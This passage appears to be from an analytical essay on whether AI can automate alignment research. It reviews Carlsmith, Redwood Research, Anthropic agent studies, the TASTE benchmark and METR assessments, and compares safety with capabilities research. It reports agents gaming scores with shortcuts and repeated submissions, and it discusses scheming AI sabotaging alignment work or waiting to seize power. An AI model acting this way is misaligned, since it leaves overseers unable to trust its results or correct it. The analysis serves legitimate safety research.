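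But the decision recurs with each new model. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI helps to assess the next. If the new generation will also do alignment research, the assessors must estimate both whether it is scheming and whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the generation after that. Human effort might be enough for the first assessment but not for later ones.

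A commenter on Carlsmith's essay had a different worry, that conceptual work could shift from one side of the milestone to the other without anyone noticing. An AI that does everything top alignment researchers do must also judge whether the separate projects add up to a workable plan. If people still have to do that, the whole effort won't go very fast. If the AI does it, building the AI may take more conceptual progress than Carlsmith expects. Carlsmith replied that readers could assume an AI ready to take over the research completely, and that this wouldn't change his analysis much. The commenter thought they might disagree because he was imagining a more capable AI.

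Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) considers a complete handover, in which AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors and managing the risks. It argues that these AIs must be competent and well-motivated even on philosophically confusing work that nobody can check, because making their successors trustworthy is work of that kind. It suggests judgement as good as that of top human experts as a reasonable target.

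The route that Redwood Research proposes consists mostly of experiments, so it is less of a case against Carlsmith than it sounds. Developers would first rule out scheming and anything else that could make tests of behaviour misleading. They would then build tests and improve the AI's performance on them, taking care that it doesn't merely learn the tests. So the AI must be good at conceptual research, but its developers may not have to do much of it first. The plan still depends on showing that good behaviour on work people can check carries over to work they can't. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that overseeing an AI smarter than its overseers is so hard because they have no way to obtain the correct answers. That is a reason to hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, as the Redwood Research proposal recommends.

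Carlsmith has since described a philosophical problem that it may not be possible to postpone. An AI that helps with alignment research will often explain things to people, and it may be able to predict how they will react to each way of presenting the evidence. Philosophers have no good account of where persuasion becomes manipulation. The AI can't always settle the matter by asking people, because its wording may determine their answer. Carlsmith still thinks people can recognise the most dangerous behaviour, such as killing or escaping, without sophisticated philosophy. He also expects AIs to be able to do much conceptual research, including safety cases, before anyone settles the subtler questions, though he calls this view more controversial. Even so, the example suggests that a trustworthy AI researcher may need more conceptual groundwork than his earlier essay implied.

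Conceptual work might also be easier to supervise than pessimists assume. Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that people can generally recognise philosophy that is better than what they could write themselves. Many readers can see that Derek Parfit was a superb philosopher without being able to match him. Philosophers could therefore grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, regardless of its conclusions, and the improved AIs could grade the next generation. Carlsmith likewise sees a fair amount of agreement among philosophers about which work is good, even though they disagree about the answers.

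Grading of this kind might produce an AI that reasons as well as the best human experts, which is all that Carlsmith's intermediate goal requires. But Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and still disagree. Similarly, a developer with two excellent safety assessments that reached opposite conclusions would not know which was right. People have already faced this problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, has complained that although he and Christiano were both honest, others spent ten years trying to decide which of them to believe about alignment and still couldn't tell who was right.

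## How well AI does alignment research today

AI agents can already do useful alignment research when a program can score the results. In two studies from 2026, agents at Anthropic found better methods than experienced researchers did, although both comparisons favoured the agents. AI does worse when experts have to judge the work. The best models are still poor at telling which research proposals deserve funding and time, and they have only recently begun to design passable tests of other AI systems.

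### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, where a strong student model learns from a weaker teacher. Burns and colleagues studied this problem in 2023, and Wen and colleagues used the same metric, performance gap recovered, which is 1 when the student closes the whole gap.

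Wen and colleagues chose small models so each training run took less than two hours. The student had about eight times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) as the teacher, and its main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then worked on the problem for five days and found a method that scored 0.97, meaning the student did almost as well as it would have with correct answers. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

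The agents never saw the correct answers. Each one proposed an idea, wrote the code, trained a student and submitted the student's predictions to a separate program, which returned a score. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and could reuse each other's code. Wen and colleagues didn't prescribe a procedure, because agents in earlier trials had done worse when they had to follow fixed steps. Without them, agents often ran a small experiment to test an assumption before starting a full training run, as a good human researcher would.

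Most of the methods they found were fairly simple. The researchers describe five of them in detail, and all five scored far above 0.23.

| What the method does | Score |
|---|---|
| Looks inside the student for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones, and gives more weight to the teacher's labels that agree with it | 0.93 |
| Estimates when the teacher tends to be wrong, and corrects its labels | 0.78 |
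| Keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student groups similar examples | 0.75 |
| Trains first on the labels the teacher is surest of, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Relies less on labels that the student finds hard to learn | 0.62 |

The researchers had expected many of the agents' directions to fail. On this problem, they needed far less time to understand and check the agents' methods than they would have needed to devise them. They expect that to change if developers reward agents only for their scores, because nothing would then keep the methods understandable.

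The result doesn't show that an agent is a better researcher than a human hour for hour. The two human researchers tuned existing methods and didn't try to invent new ones. If they worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. But an agent-hour cost about $22, and a company can buy thousands of them at once, which it can't do with alignment researchers' hours.

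A bigger limitation is that the search depended on correct answers, which the agents never saw. The scoring program used those answers to grade predictions, and the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they learned a little more from each score about which methods worked. People who supervise a superhuman AI will face problems without known answers, where they couldn't run this search. They would have to find a method on problems with known answers and hope it works on the others. How well the methods carry over to new problems therefore matters more than the 0.97.

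Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems, with mixed results. They changed the settings but not the methods themselves. The better method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where most human-tuned methods scored around 0.2. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

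The researchers also tried the label-correcting method from the table on Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's own training system. The method had recovered 78% of the gap between two small models, but here it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they only had it choose between A and B without any reasoning. One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence about the other methods, but it was the study's only test on a model that people actually use.

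The agents got some of their high scores by using shortcuts instead of solving the problem. In mathematics, an agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers therefore kept mathematics and programming out of the main search and used them only to test finished methods. The usual precaution of testing on harder or unfamiliar questions didn't expose the shortcuts, because they worked on those questions too.

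People also contributed some easily overlooked judgement. In the main experiment, Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from. Writing these directions takes a researcher very little time, but a second team of nine agents without them improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, because the agents soon settled on the same few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions.

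Wen and colleagues think it is debatable whether agents need research taste, or only enough variety in their ideas, if what counts is the final result. A crude idea may beat an elegant one, and an agent that can try hundreds of ideas will find out which work best. Replacing judgement with experiments in this way would let AI speed up research well beyond the limit set by Amdahl's law, but it requires a trustworthy score. The researchers accept this, and say that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming.

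They also hope that success on this checkable problem would help with problems that are hard to check. If a weak supervisor could reliably bring out everything a stronger model knows, people could use their own imperfect judgements to train AI for work that nobody can score. That would get around the lag in AI judgement. But this would take a method that works in general, and the drop from 0.94 on mathematics to 0.47 on code suggests that the agents haven't found one.

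### Failures that already have tests

Weak-to-strong supervision is only one research problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that developers already know how to measure. These behaviours included deception, making up facts, revealing private information, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals).

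For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Other agents first surveyed the published research for them. An agent then chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Next, it trained a small open model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

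Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five public tests. On each test, a method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, a measure similar to the performance gap recovered. A method that raises a model from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, the root of their product, so neglecting any one test lowers it sharply. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

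The agents made steady progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also improved behaviour on a hidden test for every failure, and the methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further study worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with those methods also did better than the originals on almost every failure when tested with Petri, an automated tool that checks for misbehaviour in adversarial, multi-turn conversations. The Petri results are stronger evidence than the hidden test results, because the researchers had used the hidden test, but not Petri, to choose which methods to study further.

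When the agents optimised a single test, the gains didn't carry over to others. So the result depended on people choosing several dissimilar tests and checking them at length beforehand. On jailbreaks, for example, the agents had to protect the model against meaningless strings of characters, role-playing and reworded requests all at once.

#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. The human researchers' time cost $150 an hour, and an agent's cost about $4.

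These numbers are less decisive than they seem, because the people submitted written ideas and never learned how they performed. An agent whose first attempt made a model worse at mathematics could see the problem and fix it on the second, while a person's idea with the same flaw was rejected. This probably mattered a lot, because for three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. Some of those ideas might have worked if a researcher had spent an afternoon testing and revising them on a computer.

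The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by three points, the top method would look about eight points better than it was. People submitted only about four ideas per failure, so luck helped them much less. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

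On the four failures where people had a usable idea, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea. Five agents can make many attempts in that time, so their early ideas were usually no better than the best human one. The agents did better because they could try again with a score to guide them, which the human researchers couldn't do.

#### Where the ideas came from

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which assigned directions helped, possibly because researchers have written a great deal about sycophancy and jailbreaks, so an agent that reads the literature has good places to start. Variety also mattered less in this study, and the agents kept improving even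 as their ideas became slightly more alike.

Human ideas still matter. Every run began with a survey of research written by people. In one sycophancy run without the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap, compared with 29.4% in one run with it, though a single run of each kind is limited evidence. The agents also stayed close to what they had read. Of their methods for sycophancy, 98% built on an approach people had already published, training the model on its own answers after removing the sycophantic ones. Forcing the agents to be more original gave mixed results. In the Petri audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

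So the agents are good at selecting, adapting and tuning known ideas when a good test exists. Those tasks are a large part of practical safety work at an AI company, but a much smaller part of the work that worries Bowkis and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with cases where nobody knows what a good test would be.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts, so cheating didn't explain the gains. In most of these cases, the agents submitted the same model repeatedly to try for a higher score by chance.

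#### From small models to a commercial one

The method that worked on small models in the earlier study failed on a commercial one. Chen and colleagues had more success using Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training examples but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

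This matters for any plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next, because here a weaker model did much of the work of aligning a stronger one. But the 65% figure comes from Petri, which the agent also used to optimise its results, so it may overstate how well the method works. The audit covered only the ten chosen failures, while Anthropic's training targets far more. The agent also started from an early version that had already learned from some alignment examples.

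Chen and colleagues list further limits. They don't know whether the improvements would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some failures have no test because they are new or were too rare in weaker models to seem worth measuring, so agents have nothing to optimise. Feedback may also slow down. The agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train and the tests were quick, but a failure that appears only after an AI has worked on its own for days might take many long runs to observe. The researchers worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. This worry is the third premise of the argument about lagging judgement, although the researchers' own results are among the best evidence against the strongest form of that argument.

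### Choosing between proposals

Both studies started with a problem that somebody had already judged worth solving. Baig and colleagues tested how well AI makes that kind of judgment. Their benchmark, TASTE, gives a model two proposals for AI safety experiments and records whether it prefers the one that experienced researchers preferred.

Even the researchers' preferences were hard to establish. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, many of them in answer to questions that real projects had addressed. Researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards, agreement was 68% when they felt strongly confident. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had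 misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised the estimated agreement to 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although both were among the best models at general agent work. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the results can't be used to rank the models and leave some doubt about whether most of them do better than chance. But they do show that, as of August 2026, models that were good at long, checkable jobs still lacked expert-like taste in safety research. This counts against the hope that training on checkable tasks will produce general judgement as a side effect.

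Some of the shortfall may be easy to fix. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it and too little to everything else that makes a project good. Clearer instructions or a little training might correct this.

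However, TASTE is an imperfect standard because it measures whether a model agrees with experts, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones produced useful results. The experts barely agreed with each other until they had talked, so an AI that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. On the other hand, the final test leaves out close calls. Research managers often have to choose between two proposals that both look good, and models may do even worse at that.

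### What METR found

METR has tested AI on both checkable and hard-to-verify tasks, so the two can be compared using one organisation's results. On checkable tasks, Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that AI's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

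METR needed the harder tasks because its existing collection had few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do. It had noted this in January, when it also estimated a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023 (METR, 2026).

The speed of this trend is better established than the horizon at any one date. METR estimates how hard a task is from the average time of the people who completed it, but some tasks had few successful attempts and others had none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for this, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks,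 which could bias the doubling time as well as the horizons, and the reanalysis couldn't test for this.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

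Models did less well on METR's tests of judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and they designed no evaluation that METR's staff found useful. But according to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

A model can pass the bar even though none of the evaluations was useful, perhaps because the bar is a minimum standard. A competently designed evaluation may not be worth running if it measures something unimportant or repeats an existing test. Together, the two results suggest that models improved a good deal in a year but still can't replace the researchers who do this job.

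Evaluation design is an especially important example because Wen and colleagues named it as the new bottleneck. In both Anthropic studies, people chose and checked the tests, and the agents optimised against them. METR's result suggests that people will have to keep choosing and checking the tests for now. An agent that designed poor tests and then did well on them would be worse than useless, because its scores would falsely suggest safety.

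The gap also appears outside philosophy and research design. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks that employees give them than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and more verifiable. People disagree about why. Real tasks might need more judgement, or they might be harder or come with worse instructions.

### Why the size of the gap is unclear

All this evidence fits the view that AI does much better at safety work that is easy to check than at work that is hard to check. It is much weaker evidence about how large the gap is, or whether it is growing.

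In the studies by Wen and Chen, an agent received a score after every attempt, and the researchers reported the best result. A model taking TASTE gets one chance at each judgement and no feedback. The comparison therefore can't show whether the agents succeeded because they were better at the work or because they could recover from bad ideas. The hours they took to overtake the best human ideas suggest the second explanation. If so, AI may have roughly the same poor judgement on both kinds of task, but repeated attempts make it harder to see on checkable ones. Better judgement would then also improve AI's work on checkable problems by reducing the number of attempts it needs.

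The results also have no common unit. The argument about lagging judgement starts from the premise that AI improves more slowly on fuzzy tasks, but most of the evidence on these tasks measures how well models perform rather than how fast they improve. Fable 5 agrees with experts 60% of the time on TASTE, but the uncertainty is ten points, so the test could easily miss a real improvement from one model to the next. Moving from clearly below a bar to slightly above it in a year might be slow or very fast progress, and there is no way to convert it into a doubling time to compare with the 3.6 months for checkable tasks. Matt Putz, who worked on the METR report, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

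We also learn little from tests of judgement about tasks on which the experts are systematically wrong. A model that made the same mistakes as the experts would score well on TASTE, while one that avoided them might score badly. Poor judgement is still the most likely reason for a model to do no better than chance, so the low scores aren't reassuring. But the test will become less informative as models approach the experts' level, when developers will most want to know whether they can rely on the models.

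In the two-date model, useful AI help has already begun for the part of alignment research that involves reducing a known failure on a good set of tests. Poor judgement isn't holding that help back much. The lag therefore doesn't delay all AI assistance with safety, and the more pessimistic rows of the model's table, in which no help arrives before the danger does, don't describe the whole field.

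How much this helps depends on how much of the remaining work resembles that part, which none of these studies measured. They measured how well agents solved the problems they were given, whereas the total S counts progress toward making a dangerous system safe. Closing most of the gap on a sycophancy test may contribute a lot to that progress or almost nothing. The studies also didn't measure how much faster a safety team works with such agents, though METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question for Anthropic's AI research as a whole.

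Combining the two approaches could make one of the fuzzy tasks easier to measure. Suppose an AI designs a test for some failure, and agents then train a model to do well on it. If the model also behaves better on hidden tests that people built for the same failure, the AI's test was probably good, and nobody has to rely on experts' first impressions of its design. This would work for sycophancy and other failures that people already know how to measure. For a failure that nobody can measure yet, there would be no hidden tests, and researchers would still have to decide by argument whether the AI's test was good.

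## Whether capabilities research meets the same obstacle

Poor judgement hampers any kind of research. If it slows capabilities research as much as alignment research, dangerous capabilities and AI's help with safety will both come later. But if capabilities researchers can mostly work around it, dangerous capabilities will arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise, while safety research will still have to wait for better AI.

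### The case that both fields suffer

Much of capabilities research consists of raising scores, which gives it a reputation for being easy to automate. Carlsmith isn't a capabilities researcher, but his impression is that the work also takes creativity and taste, because somebody has to think of hypotheses, interpret the data and decide which experiments to run first. An AI that does these things badly will waste a company's computing power.

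Capabilities researchers also run into the failures that worry alignment researchers. Models already cheat on coding tasks, and coding is central to AI development. Carlsmith imagines a company that asks its AI for an overall plan to build human-level AI. If the AI has learned to please its users, the plan may fail because it repeats the company's mistaken beliefs about what makes AI capable.

Carlsmith therefore expects difficulty with evaluation to slow the capabilities feedback loop, and he expects companies to work hard to solve the problem. They want AI that can design products, plan business strategy and look for new cancer treatments, all of which are difficult to score. Scalable oversight, a family of techniques for judging such work, uses AI to help people evaluate what other AIs produce. Carlsmith considers it as central to capabilities research as to safety. If developers learn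 to automate expert work in biology or physics, he expects much of what they learn to carry over to alignment.

Once companies knew how to train good judgement, the lack of it would no longer hold back capabilities research either. The dates of dangerous capabilities and of AI help with safety research would at least shift together, which in the two-date model is better than a delay to the help alone.

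Carlsmith warns against relying too heavily on the comparison. One reason is that errors usually do less harm in capabilities research. If an AI suggests ten changes to a training method and six are useless, the team can test all ten, keep four and lose only some computing power. But if the AI writes ten arguments that various models are safe to release, and one has a flaw that nobody notices, the nine good arguments don't make up for releasing the tenth model. A team can therefore use a mediocre AI to improve training methods long before it could rely on the same AI for safety arguments.

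The techniques that alignment researchers had hoped to borrow may also come too late. A company whose AI can do capabilities research may put nearly all its AI labour into that research and leave biology for later, when better AI could do it faster. The techniques would then appear near the end of a very rapid rise in AI ability, with little time left to use them and a greater risk that the AI is scheming.

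Scheming would undermine the comparison. An AI with poor judgement will probably show it in many fields, but a scheming AI could do excellent capabilities research and deliberately poor alignment research. Developers could therefore learn little from its success in other sciences about how far to trust it on alignment.

Carlsmith also mentions a more practical difference. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work for an AI to learn from and few experts to grade its attempts. Even a good general technique for teaching judgement would need both the examples and the experts.

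### Feedback that is direct and safe

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin describes a trade-off between feedback that measures the outcome people care about and feedback that is safe to collect. He compares it to drug testing. Testing a new drug on cells in a dish harms nobody but may not predict what the drug does in a person. Giving it to patients is far more informative, but a dangerous drug may kill a patient before anyone learns that it is dangerous. Griffin suspects that the trade-off is much worse for alignment than for capabilities.

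For comparison, he describes three ways to train an AI to make money. The AI could try to increase the value of a simulated trading account, then a real one, and finally a whole company by any legal means. Each step measures economic ability more directly and carries more financial and legal risk, but the risk rises gradually. Even at the last step, an irresponsible company could survive several failures and learn from each.

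Outcomes like profit also help people evaluate work that nobody can judge directly. A document about company culture is hard to assess, but a company can check its profits afterwards. Similarly, benchmark results eventually show whether a doubtful idea for improving AI worked. This feedback may be rare, though Griffin thinks rarity is about equally a problem for safety and capabilities research. He claims only that the danger of building more capable AI doesn't come from measuring its capabilities, not that building it is safe.

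Alignment research on a very powerful system has no such final test, since nobody can observe the catastrophe and then adjust the training. Safe substitutes, such as reviewers' approval, may reward research that only looks good. A bad alignment idea could therefore go unnoticed until people depend on it, whereas benchmarks eventually expose a bad capabilities idea.

Griffin's argument applies most to failures that could be catastrophic the first time they happen, and less to everyday ones. A chatbot that flatters its users does real but recoverable harm, and its developer can discover the problem from ordinary use, retrain the chatbot and check whether users get more honest answers. Griffin acknowledges that part of the disagreement is over how much researchers can learn from everyday failures about catastrophic ones.

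#### The objection from gradual progress

A commenter on Griffin's note is reassured by how smoothly AI has improved. Progress has been rapid, but companies now release models more often, so each is only a little more capable than the last. If that continues, developers won't have to leap from a harmless system to an overwhelming one. They can observe how each system behaves, correct what goes wrong and apply the lesson to the next. The commenter thinks sudden jumps in a few years are possible but unlikely.

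This reply works well for failures that grow gradually. If one model lies in 2% of long tasks and its successor in 3%, the developer has a warning and something to work on. Small steps help much less when bad behaviour depends on an opportunity. An AI waiting until it could successfully seize power would behave well at every level below that point, however many there were.

Gradual progress can also be too fast to learn from. If it takes six months of use to discover how a model misbehaves, the newest model is by then six months of progress ahead of the one people understand. Doubling the speed of progress would widen that gap to what used to take a year. More frequent releases would divide the gap into smaller steps without shrinking it.

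### A forecast for ten research areas

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* quantifies the comparison by asking in what order AI would speed up ten selected research areas, five in safety and five in capabilities, to ten times today's pace. The safety areas are interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), alignment theory, scalable oversight, AI control (ways to get useful work from an AI that may be misaligned) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The capabilities areas are pretraining methods, later stages of training, data generation, the software that turns models into agents, and the efficiency of training and running models.

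The author scored each area from one to ten on seven factors, with higher scores meaning that AI should speed up the area more easily. The averages, weighted by the importance of each factor, were 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities.

| What a high score means | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results give clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
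| Work is engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Scheming AI is unlikely to interfere | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Companies want to automate it | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| AI has plenty of examples to learn from | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Tasks are short | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Progress needs labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |

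The last column is the difference between the two averages multiplied by the factor's weight and divided by 8.6, the sum of the weights. Feedback quality accounts for 1.18 of the 1.24-point gap. Without that factor, the averages are nearly equal, at about 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities.

Despite the tie, the fields differ in other ways. Three other factors together favour capabilities by about a point, but safety makes up for them with one large advantage, its lower need for computing power. A company that suddenly gains a thousand capable AI researchers can't give each of them a large training run, but it can set many of them to work on theory or on tests of small models. The forecast scores alignment theory at 10 on this factor and pretraining methods at only 2.12. If computing power limited capabilities research no more than safety research, the overall gap would grow to about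 2.3 points.

All these scores are judgements. The author spent about a week on the forecast, skimmed papers and AI-written summaries of each area, and combined personal ratings with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, weighted five to three in favour of the personal ratings. The author is also unsure of the weights. A gap of 1.24 points cannot be converted into months, so the forecast can suggest an order but not how long capabilities would be ahead.

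Safety and capabilities scores also overlap. Tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93), AI control (5.78) and interpretability (5.53) all score higher than pretraining methods (5.37), which need so much computing power. Alignment theory has the lowest score of all, at 4.04, and leaving it out raises the safety average to 5.50. The gap is less worrying if theory can wait until AI is good enough to help with it, but if safety depends on theory, the 4.04 is more worrying than the average.

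#### When capabilities become slow to measure

One of the forecast's commenters argued that capabilities researchers are about to lose some of their good feedback. Researchers can test an AI that handles five-minute jobs in five minutes. Once an AI does well at most week-long jobs, the obvious test is to give it harder jobs and wait, and researchers face another long wait after every change to the model. They must then speed up the tests or rely on a quicker substitute that may not measure what they want.

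The commenter exempted efficiency research, which holds capability constant and measures cost, and pretraining, which has an easily computed substitute in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Feedback could still get worse in the other three areas (later training, data generation and agent software). If their feedback scores fell to the safety average, the gap between safety and capabilities would halve, from 1.24 points to about 0.62.

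The forecast's author had rated task length as neutral but was open to changing that. The commenter later decided the point was really about feedback. Many safety experiments already use short substitutes because the long, natural experiment is too dangerous, so safety researchers would lose less from longer tasks than capabilities researchers would. The title of the report by Kinniment and colleagues supports the premise by describing the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure, but it also describes them as improving rapidly, so worse measurement hasn't yet stopped progress.

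Another reader suggested that it also matters whether a field can use large amounts of mediocre work, a factor the forecast leaves out. Mediocre ideas for pretraining are probably worth little, however many there are, but AI control researchers can use a large set of examples in which an attacker hides a flaw in code, even if the tricks would fool only amateurs. The author agreed that this would favour AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities in safety research, and data generation in capabilities research, all areas where AI with poor judgement can already help.

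### What happened at Anthropic

Part of the forecast is already out of date. In an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks on the question, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

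METR is very unsure of the figure and wouldn't be surprised if the true value were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

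*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that someone who looked only at released models could see steady progress with one sudden jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. The unreleased models are evidence for a lasting acceleration.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

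Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance. METR also warns that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That is probably the most regrettable gap for the argument about lagging judgement, because the analysis might have shown whether researchers' own taste now limits the pace.

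Even with these doubts, the assessment is evidence against a strong form of Carlsmith's comfort. AI has made capabilities research much faster despite its poor judgement. The result also surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

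But the doubling applies to tasks with clear answers. AI may be accelerating progress on those tasks and leaving fuzzy ones further behind. That would make dangers that need no judgement, such as breaking into computers, more worrying, but it would be little evidence about other dangers. There is also no equivalent assessment for safety research, where the same models may have helped by a different amount.

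In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. So the acceleration may have begun to matter before anyone had shown a similar gain in safety.

### What faster coding does for research

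If faster coding were enough, AI could double the pace of capabilities research without good research taste. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In a July note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) asked how much faster research must have become if the figure is roughly right. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

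Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. In the simplest version of his model,

research speed-up = (increase in code)^α × (increase in other work)^(1 − α)

where α is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If α is one half and AI gives no help at all with the other work, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

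Eight times as much code is more than Amdahl's law would allow if half the work stays at human speed and the two halves must grow in fixed proportion. Even infinitely fast coding could then only double a researcher's output, including the amount of code, because each piece of code would need its share of thinking, and researchers would have at most twice as much time to think. So either researchers can replace some thinking with more code, or much of the new code isn't useful.

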